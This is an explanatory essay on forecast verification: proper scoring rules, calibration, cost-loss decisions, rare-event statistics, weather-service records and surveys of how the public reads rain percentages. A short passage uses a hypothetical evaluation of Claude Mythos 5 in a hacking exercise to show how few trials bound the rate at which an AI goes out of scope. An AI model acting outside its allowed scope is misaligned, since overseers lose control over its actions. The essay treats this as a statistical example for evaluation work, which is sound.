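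Combining records from different places can make a forecaster appear skilled when they are not. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another, and a forecaster gives each town its own base rate every day, which takes no skill. Combining the two towns into one record gives a base rate of 30%, an uncertainty of 0.21 and a resolution of 0.04, and so a skill score of 19%. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns about this and about the opposite mistake of dividing a record into groups too small to trust.

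Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that skill is no longer strictly proper if the base rate comes from the same days as the forecasts, except in very large samples, because each forecast day also affects the standard of comparison. They would rather give up other attractive properties of a score than properness.

### The reliability diagram and the logarithmic score

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event then happened on the vertical axis. Each level of forecast is a point. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster the points lie on the diagonal, as the first forecaster's do at 10%, 50% and 80%. Points below the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The second forecaster's point for 0% is above the diagonal, at a height of 10%, and the point for 100% is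 below it, at 80%. The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. A completely flat line means the forecaster has no resolution.

Brier's 1950 paper contained the numbers for such a diagram, from 85 trial forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

A good diagram also shows how many forecasts each point is based on. The first forecaster's 80% point is based on only 20 days, so chance alone could have put it at 60% or 95%.

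The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores 0.22, and a forecast of 10% scores 2.3. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it differs sharply from the Brier score near 0% and 100%. The second forecaster stated 0% on 40 days, and it rained on four of them. Those four days add 0.04 to the forecaster's average Brier score. They make the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the later forecasts are, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

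The two scores also treat small probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1%, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second forecaster thought the event 100 times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Scores measure only quality, one of three kinds of merit that Murphy (1993) distinguished in *What is a good forecast?*. Quality is agreement between the forecasts and what happened. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster thinks. Value is the benefit people get by using the forecasts to make decisions.

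*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains, for yes-or-no events, that a proper score connects consistency and quality because a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to hide a belief. Quality and value can still differ. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone. Conversely, a computer model may predict scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. Most scores would rate this forecast as poor, though it would be useful to a forecaster preparing a regional outlook.

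### When to act on a probability

The value of a forecast depends on the choices open to the person who receives it. The simplest case has two choices. A precaution costs *C*. If the harmful event happens without the precaution, the loss is *L*, and the precaution would have prevented all of it. With a probability *p* of harm:

- taking the precaution costs *C*, whatever happens;
- doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average.

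Taking the precaution is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Wilks traces this cost-loss rule to a 1950 paper by Thompson, and a similar scheme for categorical forecasts to Ångström in 1922. Gringorten derived an equivalent model, also in 1950, to argue that forecasters and decision makers should keep to separate jobs. Probability forecasts make this possible because the forecaster needs to know only about the weather, and the user supplies *C* and *L*.

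Suppose the chance of a flood this week is 2%. A hospital by the river can move its generators and patients for $1 million, and would lose $100 million if it left them in place and a flood came. Moving them is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 1%, so the hospital should move them. Over 100 such weeks, moving them every time would cost $100 million, while leaving them in place would lose $200 million in about two floods. The move would be unnecessary about 98 times, but it would still be the right policy. A warehouse next door can move its stock for $1 million and would lose $10 million in a flood. Its threshold is 10%, so it should do nothing, even though it should trust the same 2% forecast.

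If the forecast said "low" instead of 2%, and "low" covered everything from 0.1% to 5%, the warehouse could still decide, because the whole range is below its threshold. The hospital couldn't, because its average loss from doing nothing would be somewhere between $100,000 and $5 million, and the precaution costs $1 million. If nobody had published the range, the warehouse couldn't decide either.

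Anthropic's August 2026 rating raises a further difficulty because it applies to expected harm, which is already a probability multiplied by a loss. An official could in principle compare expected harm with the cost of a precaution, but would need the harm as an amount, in lives or money, and an estimate of how much of it the precaution would prevent. In the hospital's case, a precaution that saved only half the $100 million would have a threshold of 2% instead of 1%.

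The rule relies on averages, but some losses are too large to average out. Wilks describes how economists handle this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to a person. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $1,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000 is risk-averse, and a risk-averse owner whom a flood would ruin should take precautions at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. A government facing an irreversible loss may reason in the same way.

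The rule also shows what users lose when they get only a single categorical forecast. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared rain forecasts for Europe in the summer of 2014 from ECMWF's most detailed single run and from its ensemble. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost-loss ratio, and the single run was no better than the base rate for users whose ratio was very low or very high. A user with a low ratio needs to know about small chances, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out.

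The same article draws on a result that Murphy published in 1966. If users' cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Brier skill score would equal the savings from a set of forecasts as a share of the savings from perfect forecasts. The first forecaster's 30% skill would mean 30% of the possible savings. A Brier score therefore gives almost no weight to users with thresholds below 1%, because they make up only a hundredth of that hypothetical population. These users have cheap precautions available against enormous losses, and the difference between a probability of 1% and one of 1 in 10,000 can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

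### Events that hardly ever happen

When an event is rare, a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score without knowing anything. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who states 0% every time scores 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. Skill corrects for this, but when the record contains few events, one more or one fewer can change it completely.

Often the record contains no events. If an event has probability *r* in each independent trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Rates that make this chance less than 5% are hard to believe, so the highest plausible rate solves (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a value very close to 3/*n* when the rate is small. With no failures in 300 trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it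 is below 1 in a million takes 3 million.

If Claude Mythos 5 had stayed within scope in all 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, the evidence would still have been compatible with it going out of scope at a rate as high as about 7%. That bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situation of interest. Even 3 million runs of the same test would establish little about a situation that the test leaves out.

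### The trillion forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a good track record does not show that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. Part of their case is a thought experiment in which two forecasters, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability. F always states it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so an event with a 1 in a million chance gets 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is undetectable in practice.

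The arithmetic supports the trillion figure. G's floor, ε, is 0.01, so G errs only on the 1% of events with true chances below ε, and only slightly. This makes its average Brier score worse by only ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Luck makes the score on a single event vary by about 0.2, some 600,000 times as much. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, and a full calculation gives about 1.9 trillion forecasts.

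Most of the luck comes from F and G forecasting different sets of events. If they forecast the same events, they give identical probabilities for 99 events in 100 and get identical scores on them, so luck affects the comparison only through the other 1%. F is then ahead at least 95% of the time after about 100,000 forecasts. Roughly 1,000 of these are for events with true chances below 1%, and about five of those events happen. With the logarithmic score, it takes about 140,000 forecasts. The required number grows with 1/ε², instead of the 1/ε⁶ in Narayanan and Kapoor's notes.

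After only 400 shared events, F is ahead about 96% of the time, because only about four of those events had chances below 1% and probably none of the four has happened. F would be ahead almost as often if G were right and each of the four had a true chance of 1%, so this early lead is almost no evidence that F is better. The lead becomes less dependable as the first rare events occur, and around 10,000 forecasts F is ahead less than 80% of the time. It becomes dependable despite this kind of bad luck only at about 100,000 forecasts.

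A hundred rain gauges with four forecasts a day supply 100,000 forecasts in about eight months, although neighbouring gauges share their weather, so a careful analyst would want more. The Weather Bureau's Western Region scored its regional and local forecasters side by side in this way in 1965. G's error can also be detected without comparing G with F. In 100,000 forecasts, G would state exactly 1% about 1,000 times. If those forecasts were accurate, about ten events would follow, but only about five would occur. Overestimation of small risks is therefore detectable where the events are numerous and somebody records the outcomes.

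Fewer forecasts are needed if the events are known in advance to be improbable. F and G need so many partly because 99% of their events provide no information about small probabilities. Showing that a risk estimate is too high takes far fewer events than confirming a tiny one. If a forecaster gave each of 300 comparable events a 1% chance and none happened, that would be enough to say that 1% was too high. Supporting a rival's figure of 1 in a million would take 3 million comparable events without one happening.

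Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes forecasters towards high figures. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who states 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of the right figure does better to choose one near the top of the plausible range. In their notes, they argue more exactly that a proper score leads an uncertain forecaster to state the average of that range. A forecaster who thinks 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally plausible should state about 0.28%, several times what most people would call the middle of the range. But the cost-loss rule requires the same number, because the average loss depends on the average probability. If the forecaster's beliefs are sensible, the high figure is the right one to act on. Scoring can settle whether they are sensible only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

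There are no recorded outcomes against which to score forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Two forecasters who have both predicted elections well for years may put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% and 1 in a million, and their election scores will provide almost no evidence about who is right. Forecasters could compete to predict smaller AI incidents, and the record of those could be long enough to score. But how much their success would tell us about their forecasts of a catastrophe depends on how similar the smaller incidents are to one, which no scoring rule can measure.

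## How accurate weather probabilities have been

Forecasters in the Philadelphia trial of 1963–65 issued 7,310 rain probabilities. For half of them, Stallard printed how often the forecasters gave each probability and how many of those periods were wet. The table shows the share of periods with measurable rain at the airport, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Hours are counted from the time of the weather map the forecaster used.

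| Stated chance | 12–24 hours | 24–36 hours | 36–48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 3% (781) | 5% (680) | 7% (285) |
| 10% | 10% (198) | 11% (304) | 16% (191) |
| 20% | 19% (157) | 25% (197) | 21% (124) |
| 30% | 33% (68) | 34% (70) | 34% (46) |
| 40% | 37% (49) | 44% (55) | 33% (30) |
| 50% | 52% (23) | 54% (24) | 31% (16) |
| 60% | 61% (61) | 50% (70) | 52% (27) |
| 70% | 69% (32) | 69% (29) | 70% (10) |
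| 80% | 80% (35) | 84% (19) | 100% (2) |
| 90% | 83% (41) | 80% (15) | 0% (1) |
| Over 90% | 89% (18) | – | – |

Rain forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead were very well calibrated. For stated chances up to 80%, the actual frequency of rain was within three percentage points of the forecast. Above 80%, forecasters were slightly overconfident.

The last column is less consistent, though some of that may be luck. Rain followed only five of the 16 forecasts of 50%, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer about one time in ten.

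The forecasters' longer-range forecasts were worse mainly because they had less resolution. They gave a chance of 70% or more in 9% of their forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead, but in only 2% of those for 36 to 48 hours ahead. At the longer range they stayed closer to the base rate, as forecasters should when they know less.

Stallard's group put the improvement over the base rate at 53% for the same afternoon, 41% for 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% for 24 to 36 hours and 5% for 36 to 48 hours. The sudden drop at the end is partly an artefact of the group's method, which calculated a percentage improvement for each forecast level and averaged them, weighted by the number of forecasts. One 90% forecast before a dry period counted as minus 1,925% and lowered the average by more than two points. Scoring all the forecasts together, now the usual method, gives 40%, 24% and 11% for the last three periods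 from the same counts.

The office also checked its forecasts against ten weather stations between Baltimore and Newark, from September 1964 to January 1965. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, the improvement over the base rate rose from 40% to 55%, though the forecasts were the same. A single gauge is either wet or dry, so a 30% forecast can never match it exactly, but it can match ten gauges if three are wet. The group also changed what counted as rain at the ten stations. Skill figures are hard to compare between programmes that define the event differently.

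### Forecasters and their guidance

In the Western Region's trial over the winter of 1965–66, according to Diemer, the regional centres' probabilities beat the base rate by 14% on average for the first 36 hours, and the local forecasters' beat it by 21%. From 36 to 72 hours ahead, the gains were 3% and 6%. The local forecasters saw the centre's probability before choosing their own, so the extra seven points in the first 36 hours are what they added to it, and they might have done worse without it. In a separate test, forecasters wrote down a probability before the guidance arrived and another afterwards, and the second was better.

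The region's forecasters gave chances of 60%, 70% and 80% too often, a fault the Philadelphia forecasters mostly avoided, and had more skill with very low figures. Headquarters told stations in dry places to be careful with high probabilities and to use 2% and 5% more often.

By the 1970s there was evidence from other parts of the country. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Its sample of Weather Service rain forecasts had an average skill of about 31% across all lead times, which is between the Philadelphia office's results for 12 to 24 hours ahead and its results for 24 to 36 hours ahead.

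Statistical guidance beat local forecasters when it first appeared. Dallavalle, in *The Early Years*, describes a test from July 1968 to June 1969 in which the new equations had better Brier scores and calibration than forecasters at 11 local offices. The Bureau did not send out the equations' results for the first seven months of that test, so the forecasters were working without them. Later comparisons favored the local forecasters. The National Weather Service (1981) found that local offices' rain and temperature forecasts beat central guidance nationwide between 1973 and 1977, though by a margin that generally shrank. It scored rain by percent correct, a poor measure, but a longer record of probabilities shows the same pattern. Dallavalle reports that from 1966 to 2003 the skill of local and automatic rain forecasts in the cooler half of the year rose and fell together, with the local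 forecasters adding some information. He attributes most of the long-run improvement to the guidance and the computer models behind it. He worked in the laboratory that produced the guidance, but the only other obvious explanation for the two records moving together is that some winters are easier to forecast than others.

The improvement was large. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked 12.8 million rain probabilities from the Weather Service and two companies in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, covering 734 places across the United States from November 2008 to October 2010. In the north-east, the Weather Service's forecasts for about 37 to 49 hours ahead had a skill of 43% in the cooler half of the year and 32% in the warmer half. The Philadelphia forecasters had a skill of 11% at almost the same range, for the same 12 hours of the day. Even the three-day forecasts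 of 2008–10 had at least as much skill as Philadelphia's forecasts for 24 to 36 hours ahead. These figures predate the machine-learning ensembles that weather services introduced in 2025.

The Weather Service's probabilities were too low on average. Its three-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 16% chance of rain, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of that gap came from the service's website, which never showed a 0% chance and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues therefore counted a blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would.

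### Commercial forecasts

Most Americans don't get their forecast directly from the Weather Service. The Weather Channel, a cable network with a popular website, edits and publishes its own rain probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 of them for 42 places over 14 months from November 2004. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. This overstatement is called wet bias. It was worst in the warmer half of the year, when same-day forecasts averaged 26% and it rained 18% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

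The same-day test was a little unfair to the company because Bickel and Kim counted only rain that fell after they had copied the forecast, which could leave less than the full 12 hours. But the next day's forecasts, which didn't have this problem, were also too high, averaging 24.5% while it rained 21% of the time. The company's definition can't explain the bias either, because it published the highest chance of rain for any single hour, and the chance of rain at some point in the 12 hours is at least that high.

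Bickel and Kim suspected that the editing software was the cause. The company's forecasters edited the description rather than the probability, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the numbers that fit the new words. Anything up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 25% as more or less the same.

The bias at the low end was small in the 2008–10 data, at least for forecasts one to nine days ahead. After a 20% forecast, it rained 17% of the time in *TWC Southeast*, 18% in *TWC Central* and 16% in *TWC West*, three regional tables from the study by Bickel and colleagues. The tables leave out same-day forecasts, where the earlier study had found the worst bias, so they can't show whether the company had fixed the problem. Oddly, rain was more common after a 50% forecast than after a 60% one in all three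 regions.

That came from the longer-range forecasts, which the company's staff rarely edited. In the 2004–06 data, the site gave a 60% chance in nearly a quarter of its forecasts for eight days ahead and a 50% chance in about one in 180. The company deliberately avoided 50% because it believed people would read it as "we don't know", but it would have been a strong forecast, since the usual chance was about 21%. (The Philadelphia forecasters seem to have been similarly reluctant, using 50% only 63 times in the table above, against 134 for 40% and 158 for 60%.) With so many unjustified forecasts of 60%, the eight-day forecasts scored 12% worse than simply forecasting the base rate.

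CustomWeather, the other company in the 2011 study, also did worse than the base rate at every range from seven to 14 days. Its chief executive explained that the data it used for that range contained no real probabilities, so the company had derived them from rainfall totals. Its forecasts up to six days ahead were much better, and at that range the company could usefully distinguish 33% from 34%. Bickel and colleagues concluded that recalibrating either company's forecasts against past results would give them positive skill at all ranges, though many long-range figures far from the base rate would move closer to it.

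Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, collected about a year of forecasts from the Weather Service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and could not say which forecaster was best.

### Small chances

Even the good forecasters understated small chances of rain. When the Philadelphia forecasters put the chance under 10%, their forecasts averaged about 2% for 12 to 24 hours ahead, 3% for 24 to 36 hours and 4% for 36 to 48 hours, but it rained 3%, 5% and 7% of the time. Beyond the first day, rain was about 1.7 times as common as forecast. The error adds almost nothing to a Brier score, but a builder who covers his materials when the chance of rain reaches 4% would have left them uncovered on a 3% forecast, when it rained 5% of the time.

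Rain is also common. It fell in 18% of the periods in Philadelphia, and the smallest nonzero chance on the Western Region's list was 2%. These records don't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Dallavalle describes a system Glahn built in the early 1960s to forecast the height of the cloud base at Washington National Airport five hours ahead. Pilots most need to know about very low cloud, but it is less common and hard to predict, so the system always gave it a fairly small probability. When Glahn turned the probabilities into a single forecast by choosing the most likely category, the system never predicted the lowest cloud.

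### What made the forecasts good

The Western Region's first group of stations got base rates, guidance, monthly scores and daily practice all at once. Every station in the trial got scores and base rates, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The effect of guidance is the easiest to separate from the other factors. Except in Arizona, the centres sent no figures specific to the second group of stations, which had to guess at guidance from the centre's general wording and the figures for nearby towns. The stations did have calibration graphs and base rates, though four borrowed a neighbour's, and most still became proficient. The Philadelphia forecasters were also well calibrated years before statistical guidance existed, so forecasters could learn calibration without central probabilities. The 40 years of improvement has been in resolution, which seems to have come from guidance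 and better models.

Computer guidance helps only if someone has fitted it to what happened. The Weather Channel's unedited long-range figures came from computers and were the worst it published. Bickel and Kim thought the company's human forecasters were adding considerable skill, because its forecasts were much better up to six days ahead, where people edited them. But nearer days are also easier to forecast, so the data don't show how much of the difference came from the editing.

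The best evidence that feedback helps forecasters comes from a laboratory experiment. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them different kinds of feedback before the last three. People who learned how well their stated probabilities had matched the results became better calibrated and overforecast less. Because the experimenters controlled who got which feedback, practice alone can't explain the difference.

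The same thing is much harder to show with working forecasters. Murphy (1985), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, reported a comparison he and Harald Daan had made between the first and second years of an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. By the second year the forecasters had received feedback, but they had also had another year of practice, so either could have caused any difference between the two years.

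Practice is not enough to make probabilities accurate. The Weather Channel published probabilities for tens of thousands of places, updated several times a day, and still gave a 20% chance on days when 5% would have been about right. Its staff had plenty of practice, but their software hid the number they were changing.

The case for using base rates is the simplest, since both companies' forecasts beyond about a week would have been more accurate with them. But base rates can only have given the Weather Bureau's forecasters a minimum level of accuracy, because they don't distinguish the days when an event is more likely from the days when it is less likely. An AI evaluator who wanted to copy the Bureau's forecasters couldn't tell from these records alone how much of their success came from base rates, scores or forecasting four times a day.

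From 1966, Glahn's laboratory verified forecasts from local Weather Service offices across the country and sent each station's scores to regional headquarters. It never published the scores because comparing stations was very controversial.

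## What surveys found about forecasters and the public

Verification shows how closely published probabilities matched the weather. To learn whether forecasters believed those probabilities and how the public understood them, researchers had to survey both groups.

### Forecasters who adjusted their numbers

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler first surveyed forecasters at the Travelers Weather Service, the private company that had issued the first regular public rain percentages. The results, published in 1971, suggested to them that probability forecasting had important unsolved theoretical and practical problems. They then wrote a questionnaire about twice as long for the National Weather Service. As they explain in *Probability Forecasts* (1974), they wanted to reach every meteorologist there with experience of rain probabilities, plus a sample of the technicians who also made them. They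 sent out 1,015 questionnaires in the spring of 1972 and got 689 back, or 68%. About half the copies listed the possible answers in reverse order, to check whether people favoured whichever came first.

About half the forecasters said that their impression of how the public read the percentages affected their forecasts. Some therefore shifted their numbers towards a yes-or-no forecast, and others towards the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 20% and two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 60%. One thinks people want a clear answer and publishes 80%. The other fears that people will take 60% to mean that rain is certain and publishes 40%. The public gets very different forecasts from two people who agree about the weather, and each forecaster has worsened their expected Brier score by 0.04.

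This is hard to reconcile with the good calibration that Murphy and Winkler reported for American rain forecasts a few years later. The shifts may have been small, or they may have cancelled out. Suppose one forecaster publishes 70% when he believes 60%, and another publishes 70% equally often when he believes 80%. If both are right about the weather, it will rain on about 70% of those days. The office's reliability diagram would show its 70% forecasts as well calibrated, even though they no longer distinguished the 60% days from the 80% days.

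Murphy and Winkler also found "some confusion" about probability among the forecasters themselves, and recommended a self-teaching manual as a quick and cheap way to train them all. Even specialists defined a 30% chance of rain in more than one way. The usual definition is that rain falls on 30% of similar occasions. Murphy and Winkler's 1971 paper had instead defined it for a single afternoon, using a bet in which the forecaster has no preference between a certain three dollars and a ticket that pays ten dollars if measurable rain falls. The two definitions agree for a well-calibrated forecaster. Over 100 such afternoons, 30 would be wet and the tickets would pay $300, the same total as a certain three dollars each time.

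Some weather services had not settled what event their probabilities referred to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked European weather authorities how they explained their probabilities. Robert Mureau of the Royal Dutch Meteorological Institute said the institute had found "striking" confusion when it asked people, including meteorologists, what the forecasts meant. The institute's website said that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain of rain, but it also matched 30–70% with rain "in some places" and 70–90% with rain in almost all regions, as if the number measured area. Greek officials said that their country's meteorologists disagreed about what a numerical chance of rain could mean, and rarely gave one.

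### The case against percentages

Murphy and Winkler reasoned that if forecasters thought the public was confused, and were somewhat confused themselves, then some of the public undoubtedly was too. They wanted the Weather Service to hand out a free brochure. Other meteorologists thought it should stop publishing the percentages. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) describes their argument that the public was getting little benefit from rain probabilities, since several surveys had shown that many people, even most, couldn't say what the probabilities referred to. This argument also discouraged forecasters from attaching probabilities to other kinds of weather.

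Another complaint was that a percentage is a hedge, since no outcome can prove it wrong. Supporters of the percentages conceded part of this. Sangster and Manker, the Kansas City staff who proposed changes to the programme in 1986, wrote that a 40% forecast is "both right and wrong" whatever the outcome.

One of their proposals was to cut the number of permitted probabilities from 12 or 13 to six, mainly for record-keeping rather than to help the public. They wanted a table comparing each forecaster's probability with the computer's for the same occasion. With 12 values each, the table would have 144 cells, too many to read, while six values each would give 36. In a trial over one winter, the shorter list worsened the computer guidance's Brier score by between 0.4% and 1.6%, depending on the lead time. They decided that a seventh value near the base rate was worth restoring.

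Elsewhere in the paper, Sangster and Manker warned against "loading up the forecasts with numbers". They guessed that not one person in ten, and maybe not one in a hundred, knew what "measurable precipitation" meant. They also noted that a phrase like "slight chance of showers" doesn't specify whether a shower anywhere in the area counts, or only one that reaches a given spot. As a remedy, they proposed forecasting the chance of larger amounts, 0.04 inch and sometimes 0.40 inch, in wording that saved syllables on the radio, such as "Chance of four is 70 percent." Anyone who hadn't learned that "four" meant four hundredths of an inch would have understood the forecast less well than before. Sangster and Manker were relying on public education to prevent that. The Weather Service kept its threshold of 0.01 inch.

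In Britain the objections were still being raised nearly four decades later. Ken Mylne, a specialist in ensemble forecasting at the Met Office, reviewed the evidence for his colleagues in *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023). He writes that conversations on the subject often open with "People don't understand probabilities", as though it were a known fact. He also frequently hears that people just need a yes or no, that customers want the forecaster to decide for them, and that talk of uncertainty will undermine confidence in the forecast. Because of that last worry, some people wanted the Met Office to say "confidence" instead of "uncertainty". When a research company tested both words on British users in 2014, people understood them less well than "chance" and "risk".

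Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, say that the German weather service's reliable ensemble probabilities also didn't reach outside users, because of worries that laypeople would find them hard to understand and wouldn't want to use them.

Some obstacles were practical rather than beliefs about the audience. *Operational Forecaster Uncertainty Needs and Future Roles* (Novak, Bright and Brennan, 2008), which surveyed forecast managers in the US Weather Service, found that forecasters already used guidance on uncertainty but had limited access to the data. Money and software can solve that problem, whereas the claim that people don't understand probabilities, if true, would be a reason not to issue probability forecasts.

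### Seventy-nine people in Eugene

In 1979 Murphy and Winkler joined Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, of Decision Research, to test that claim. They had noticed that the surveys critics cited asked people which event the percentage referred to, but not whether they understood the probability. As far as they knew, none of those surveys had asked the same people about forecasts in ordinary words. If "rain is likely" was just as confusing, replacing percentages with words would not make forecasts clearer.

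Seventy-nine people in Eugene, most of them students, answered an ad in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper that didn't name the topic, and earned $5 each for filling in a set of questionnaires. The first question asked them to write down what a 30% probability of precipitation today means. Of the 76 who answered it, 44 restated the probability in other numbers, such as 3 in 10, and 18 described a frequency, such as rain on 30 out of 100 days like these. The other 14 used words, and most of those added something about clouds or how long the rain might last. Almost nobody wrote anything plainly wrong.

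The next questions were multiple choice. One asked what event the 30% referred to, and gave four possible answers:

- rain during 30% of the period;
- a 30% chance of rain at any one point, such as your house;
- a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area;
- rain over 30% of the area, if it rains at all.

When the forecast gave the chance of precipitation as a number, 39% of respondents correctly chose the answer about a single point, and 56% chose "somewhere in the area". When the forecast instead said "precipitation is likely today", 28% chose the answer about a single point, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 44% chose "somewhere in the area". The sample was so small that the difference between 39% and 28% could be chance, so the study doesn't show that numbers make the event clearer. It also doesn't support the critics' view that words make it clearer.

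People understood the probability itself much better. Given an 80% chance of rain, 90% of them picked the right equivalent, and it made little difference whether the answer was worded as an 80% chance of rain or a 20% chance of none. On a harder question about what a 20% forecast means, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21% chose the answer that it would rain on exactly two of ten such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". If that answer counts as understanding, 86% understood.

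Murphy and colleagues concluded that the public's main difficulty was knowing which event the forecast was about. They admitted that their sample did not represent any particular population. In earlier trial versions of the survey, about 236 people in four other American towns did somewhat better at identifying the event than those in Eugene, with 51% choosing a single point and 43% the area. The results for the probability were much the same.

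This mistake also leads people to underestimate the chance of rain at home, because they take 30% to be the chance of rain somewhere in the county when the forecaster meant 30% for their home.

People can misunderstand how much precipitation a forecast refers to, as well as where. Sangster and Manker tabulated 12-hour periods at Bismarck, North Dakota, for the winter of 1978–79. At least a trace of snow or rain fell in 71% of them, but the total reached 0.04 inch in only 9%. Two people who both understood percentages could therefore have differed by 62 percentage points on the chance of precipitation in an average period, only because they disagreed about how much counts.

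### Five cities

In the autumn of 2002, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. They chose the cities for their different exposure to rain probabilities. The mass media had reported them in New York since 1965, in Amsterdam since 1975 and in Berlin since the late 1980s. In Milan they were available only on the internet, and the Greek media did not report them. Respondents picked the best and the worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

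The researchers counted the third answer, that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, as correct. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the four European cities did. The most popular answer in those cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Europeans also most often chose the "days" answer as the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

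Long exposure explained little of this. Amsterdam had used percentage forecasts for 27 years, but its people preferred the "time" answer, as people in Athens did. People who had lived with the forecasts for a larger share of their lives were more likely to answer correctly, but the correlation was only 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

When people answered in their own words, most again restated the number correctly. Some of those who said what the percentage referred to came up with their own set of cases. Several people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the textbook meaning with "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

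Gigerenzer and his colleagues agreed with the 1980 study by Murphy's group that people had not misunderstood the probability itself. But while Murphy's group thought people were confused about the event, rain here or rain somewhere, Gigerenzer's group thought they were confused about the reference class, the set of cases behind the 30%. A percentage for a single day doesn't specify the class, so listeners supply their own, such as hours, districts or forecasters. Gigerenzer's group compared this to a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in every ten would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

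Murphy's diagnosis implies that the forecast should say "at any one place in the county", and Gigerenzer's implies that it should say rain follows on three out of ten occasions when forecasters make this prediction. A listener could understand one point and still miss the other, so a thorough explanation needs both.

Much of the existing explanation was poor. A major Berlin newspaper printed the chance of rain on a dial every day without saying what it meant. The website of Sirmione, a town on Lake Garda, correctly warned that 70% does not mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region, but then said it meant 7 chances in 10 of rain somewhere in the region, the same mistake the Eugene students made. Even the sentence that Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed for public use contains a mistake. It describes "at least a trace" of rain in three cases out of ten, but American forecasters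 use "trace" for an amount too small to measure, which doesn't count as rain in their forecasts. In Sangster and Manker's regional tabulation for the winter of 1978–79, 538 of 2,520 periods (21%) had only a trace.

### Surveys since 2005

Rebecca Morss, Julie Demuth and Jeffrey Lazo published a survey of the American public in 2008 that asked what people wanted from forecasts as well as what they understood. Mylne takes the results from a later summary by researchers who worked with the Met Office. About 70% of respondents preferred a forecast with information about its uncertainty or were willing to receive one, and only 7% preferred a forecast without it. Most liked a percentage or a description in words better than odds of 9 to 1 against or a frequency such as "1 in 10", the format Gigerenzer recommends. When given a single predicted temperature, the vast majority formed their own idea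 of the range the actual temperature might fall in.

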